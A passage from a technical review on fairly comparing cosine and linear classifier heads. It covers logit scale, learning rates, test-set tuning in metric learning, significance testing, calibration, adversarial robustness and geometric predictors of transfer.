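The design gives two estimates of each effect. Suppose the accuracies, in the order of the table, are 77.0%, 77.1%, 77.6% and 77.7%. Normalising the class vectors then adds 0.6 points whether or not the features are normalised, and normalising the features adds 0.1. Comparing only the first and last arms would show a gain of 0.7 points, but not that nearly all of it came from the class vectors.

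### Settings that favour one head

An untuned scale usually hurts the cosine head, as it did when Shalev and colleagues trained learned class vectors at a scale of 1.

An untuned linear head makes the cosine head look better than it is. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) multiplied the logits of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 0.3 throughout training and reached 77.37% on ImageNet, compared with 76.51% for a baseline taken from another study with the same training protocol. That gain of 0.9 points is about as large as the 0.6 to 1.0 points that cosine heads gained over linear heads in the ImageNet studies described earlier. The best multiplier also depends on the network. For wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, it was about 10 with batch normalisation and about 0.01 without it.

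The best learning rate depends on the scale. Multiplying the logits by β multiplies the gradient by β, and each weight update then changes the scaled logits by another factor of β. Early in training, the logits therefore move at a speed proportional to the learning rate times β². Agarwala and colleagues found that the best learning rate was proportional to 1/β for a network without batch normalisation. Quadrupling the scale at a fixed learning rate would make early learning sixteen times faster, even though the best learning rate for such a network would fall to a quarter of its previous value. A fixed learning rate therefore favours the arm whose scale suits it. Feng and Watanabe searched for a good learning rate but then used the same one in every arm. They reported results at the scale where cosine did best, so the choice of scale didn't favour the other arms.

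Batch size matters less when comparing linear and cosine heads, since both score each image against the class vectors. It matters more when one of the losses compares images within a batch, as contrastive losses do. Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, found that larger batches generally helped, though how much varied between losses.

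Many networks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative feature entries with zero. Two vectors without negative entries can be at most 90 degrees apart, so the ReLU limits the angles a cosine head can use. *The Group Loss++* (2022) points out that such vectors occupy only 1/2ⁿ of an n-dimensional space. This fraction overstates the problem, because that region still contains n directions at right angles to each other. Ideally spread classes point in opposite directions when there are two and are close to right angles when there are many, so the restriction matters most when there are few classes.

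Liu and colleagues removed the last ReLU, and so did Gidaris and Komodakis, who reported much better recognition of new classes with their cosine head. Removing the ReLU before a linear head merges the last hidden layer and the head into a single linear operation, whereas a cosine head keeps them separate because it divides by the feature's length. The fairest solution is to train every arm with and without the ReLU and choose between the two versions using validation data.

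Biases can favour either head when the classes are unbalanced, because a linear head can store class frequencies in them. Either all four arms should have biases or none should.

### Tuning on the test set

If researchers choose settings by test accuracy, the head tested with more settings has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 11 equally good settings, the number Koromilas and colleagues tried for each normalised loss on CIFAR. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of the 11 runs will score about 0.4 points higher than a typical one.

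Metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, is the best-documented case of this problem. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that most papers in the field used no validation set. Many reported the highest test accuracy reached during training. Papers also often used a stronger backbone for the new method than for the methods it was reported to beat.

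The old baselines were also weak. One widely used implementation of the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the baselines, and many claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss.

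Musgrave and colleagues reran 13 losses, and one of them again with a method for choosing hard examples, on three datasets:

1. They gave every loss the same pretrained network, image processing, batch size and optimiser.
2. They searched for each loss's best settings in 50 steps of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try.
3. They scored each setting by fourfold cross-validation on the first half of the classes, always validating on classes absent from training.
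4. They trained ten times with the best settings, tested on the second half of the classes, and reported 95% confidence intervals.

For five of the losses, the table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. The triplet loss requires an image to be closer to another image of its own class than to an image of a different class.

| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
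|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Normalised softmax | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

Musgrave and colleagues' conclusion that the methods perform similarly is slightly too strong, since CosFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on cars, with confidence intervals of less than half a point either way. But the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, did best on birds, and none of the gains came close to 100%.

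The study's tuning procedure is a good model to follow, but its results can't show whether normalisation helps, because it normalised every feature. It also used the same fixed learning rate for the backbone with every loss, which may have suited some losses better than others. A repeat on birds with batches of 256 gave roughly the same results for every loss except one.

Around the same time as Musgrave and colleagues, Roth and colleagues compared 14 losses, with a different backbone and five runs each, and also found them much closer than the literature suggested. Changing only how triplets were chosen raised the triplet loss's score on birds from 58.5% to 62.9%, a larger difference than between most pairs of losses. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) followed Musgrave and colleagues' procedure to compare its own loss with a few strong competitors. *Three Things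 to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) still warned that methods are often tuned on the test set, and held out half of the training classes for validation instead.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance & Greediness*, compared seven losses on five datasets and found clear differences. The triplet loss was among the best at telling similar classes apart, whereas Musgrave and colleagues had found it among the weakest on birds and cars. Rankings of losses evidently depend on the experimental procedure, so a ranking from one set-up is weak evidence of how the losses would rank in another.

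### How large a gain has to be

If a network classifies a fraction p of n test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1−p)/n )

At 77% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.19 points. If two heads were tested on separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 0.27 points. A gain of 0.6 points would then be only 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.1 points.

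Both heads classify the same images, which allows a more precise, paired test. Only images that exactly one head gets right affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the cosine head alone is right on 2,650 images and the linear head alone on 2,350. The difference is 300 images, or 0.6 points. Its standard error is about √(2,650 + 2,350) images, which is 71 images or 0.14 points, so the same gain is now 4.2 standard errors. If the two heads' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one head would be right on about 35% of images instead of 10%, and the standard error would be 0.27 points again.

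The paired test accounts for the choice of test images but not for the randomness of training. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.25 points across seeds, as it did on CIFAR-100 for Koromilas and colleagues, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.35 points from this source alone. Averaging five runs per arm reduces it to 0.16. The arms can also share starting weights and data order for each seed, which allows a seed-by-seed comparison.

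### A measure for each question

Accuracy on new images of the training classes is the right measure for a classifier that will only ever see those classes. For a system that acts on its own confidence, calibration matters as well. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence, the largest softmax probability, is 80%. The expected calibration error sorts the n test images into M bins by confidence and computes

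ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of images in bin m, acc_m is the fraction of them that the network classifies correctly, and conf_m is their average confidence. For example, if 600 images have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and 400 have 0.70 and 0.60, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The scale strongly affects ECE. With a thousand evenly spread classes, a cosine head with a scale of 5 can give the right class a probability of at most 13%. Kobayashi's head at that scale was right on 69% of ImageNet images, so its ECE would be roughly 0.56. Multiplying the logits by one suitable number after training would remove most of this error without changing any answers. A fair comparison therefore fits such a number for each arm on validation images and reports the ECE before and after. It also needs a second measure, such as the cross-entropy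 loss on test images, because a head that gives every image a confidence of 77% and is right 77% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence scores don't separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

If the features will serve another task, a linear probe is the natural test, with its weight penalty tuned separately for each arm and dataset. If the system will compare features directly, a nearest-neighbour test is more relevant. Feature length may carry information in the linear-head arm, so the nearest-neighbour test for that arm should be run with both cosine and Euclidean distance.

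Checking only the nearest neighbour ignores the other matches. Musgrave and colleagues prefer MAP@R. For an image with R others of its class, MAP@R adds up the precision at each correct match among the R nearest neighbours and divides by R. With R = 10, a network that finds matches only at positions 1 and 10 scores (1 + 0.2)/10, or 12%. One that finds all ten scores 100%, although the nearest neighbour is correct in both cases.

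Compactness, separability and effective rank describe how a network arranges its features. A fair comparison should measure them on new images as well as training images, because a network can collapse its training features even when the labels are random.

### Robustness to deliberate changes

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared linear heads with heads that choose the class whose vector is nearest to the feature in Euclidean distance. If the feature and class vectors all have length 1, the squared distance between a feature and a class vector is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so a distance head chooses the same class as a cosine head. Without normalisation, the distance also depends on the vectors' lengths.

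Wang's argument is about relative changes in the scores. Suppose a feature and a class vector both have length 10 and are 89 degrees apart, and an attack moves the feature by 1. The inner product is 1.7 and can change by up to 10, nearly six times its size, while the distance is 14 and can change by at most 1, or 7%. But a large relative change in a small score need not change the predicted class. If the right class has a score of 50, a wrong class whose score rises from 1.7 to 11.7 still loses. Wang leaves open how this sensitivity affects the final prediction.

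The experimental support is mixed. Wang's method is a hybrid distance head, which compares each feature with a mixture of running class averages and averages based on the linear head's predictions. The table shows results for one network already trained on ImageNet to resist attacks.

| Head | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 78.5 | 58.3 |
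| Plain distance head | 76.5 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid head with inner products | 73.1 | 55.3 |
| Hybrid head with distances | 78.0 | 60.6 |

The plain distance head did worse than the linear one here, although another such head gained 4.6 points under one attack on CIFAR-100. The hybrid distance head improved accuracy under attack by 0.4 to 5.6 points in all 11 combinations of network and dataset. However, Wang trained it for an extra epoch or two on attacked images and did not do the same for the original networks. The tests also used only 2,500 CIFAR images or 5,000 ImageNet images, so each accuracy on CIFAR-100 has a standard error of about one point.

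In a four-arm comparison, every arm would need the same extra training and the same attacks. At least one attack should work without gradients, as one of Wang's did. The gradient of a cosine head's loss almost vanishes when the scale is large, so an attack that relies on it may fail and make the head look more robust than it is.

### Predicting failure on new classes

Transfer tests are expensive, and nobody can run them for tasks that don't exist yet. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs in the features of the original classes. They treat each class's features as a cloud of points and project the clouds onto random sets of directions. The critical number N is the smallest number of directions that leaves the clouds linearly separable at least half of the time. It satisfies

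N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes. The effective dimension D measures how many directions the clouds spread over, giving more weight to the points that matter for separating them, and the effective radius R measures their spread relative to their centres. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and falls towards 0 as each class shrinks to a point.

Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many learning rates and weight decays, and tested each with a linear probe on CIFAR-100. In networks of the same kind, effective dimension correlated with probe accuracy at 0.68 to 0.95. For CIFAR-10 accuracy, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.76. This agrees with the transfer results of Kornblith and colleagues, and with Roth and colleagues, who found that networks whose features varied in fewer directions did worse on new classes.

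Chou and colleagues then applied the measures to 20 ImageNet architectures, each available with an older set of weights and a newer, more accurate one. They predicted that the weights with higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, and were right in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. Always choosing the older weights, which is the fairer baseline, would have been right about 63% of the time. The measures also did not clearly favour either set of weights for five architectures, and for the largest vision transformer their predictions were right on only one task in nine.

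Effective dimension is a useful warning sign only when comparing networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks also have a high effective dimension but generalise badly. Chou and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on corrupted images of the original classes.
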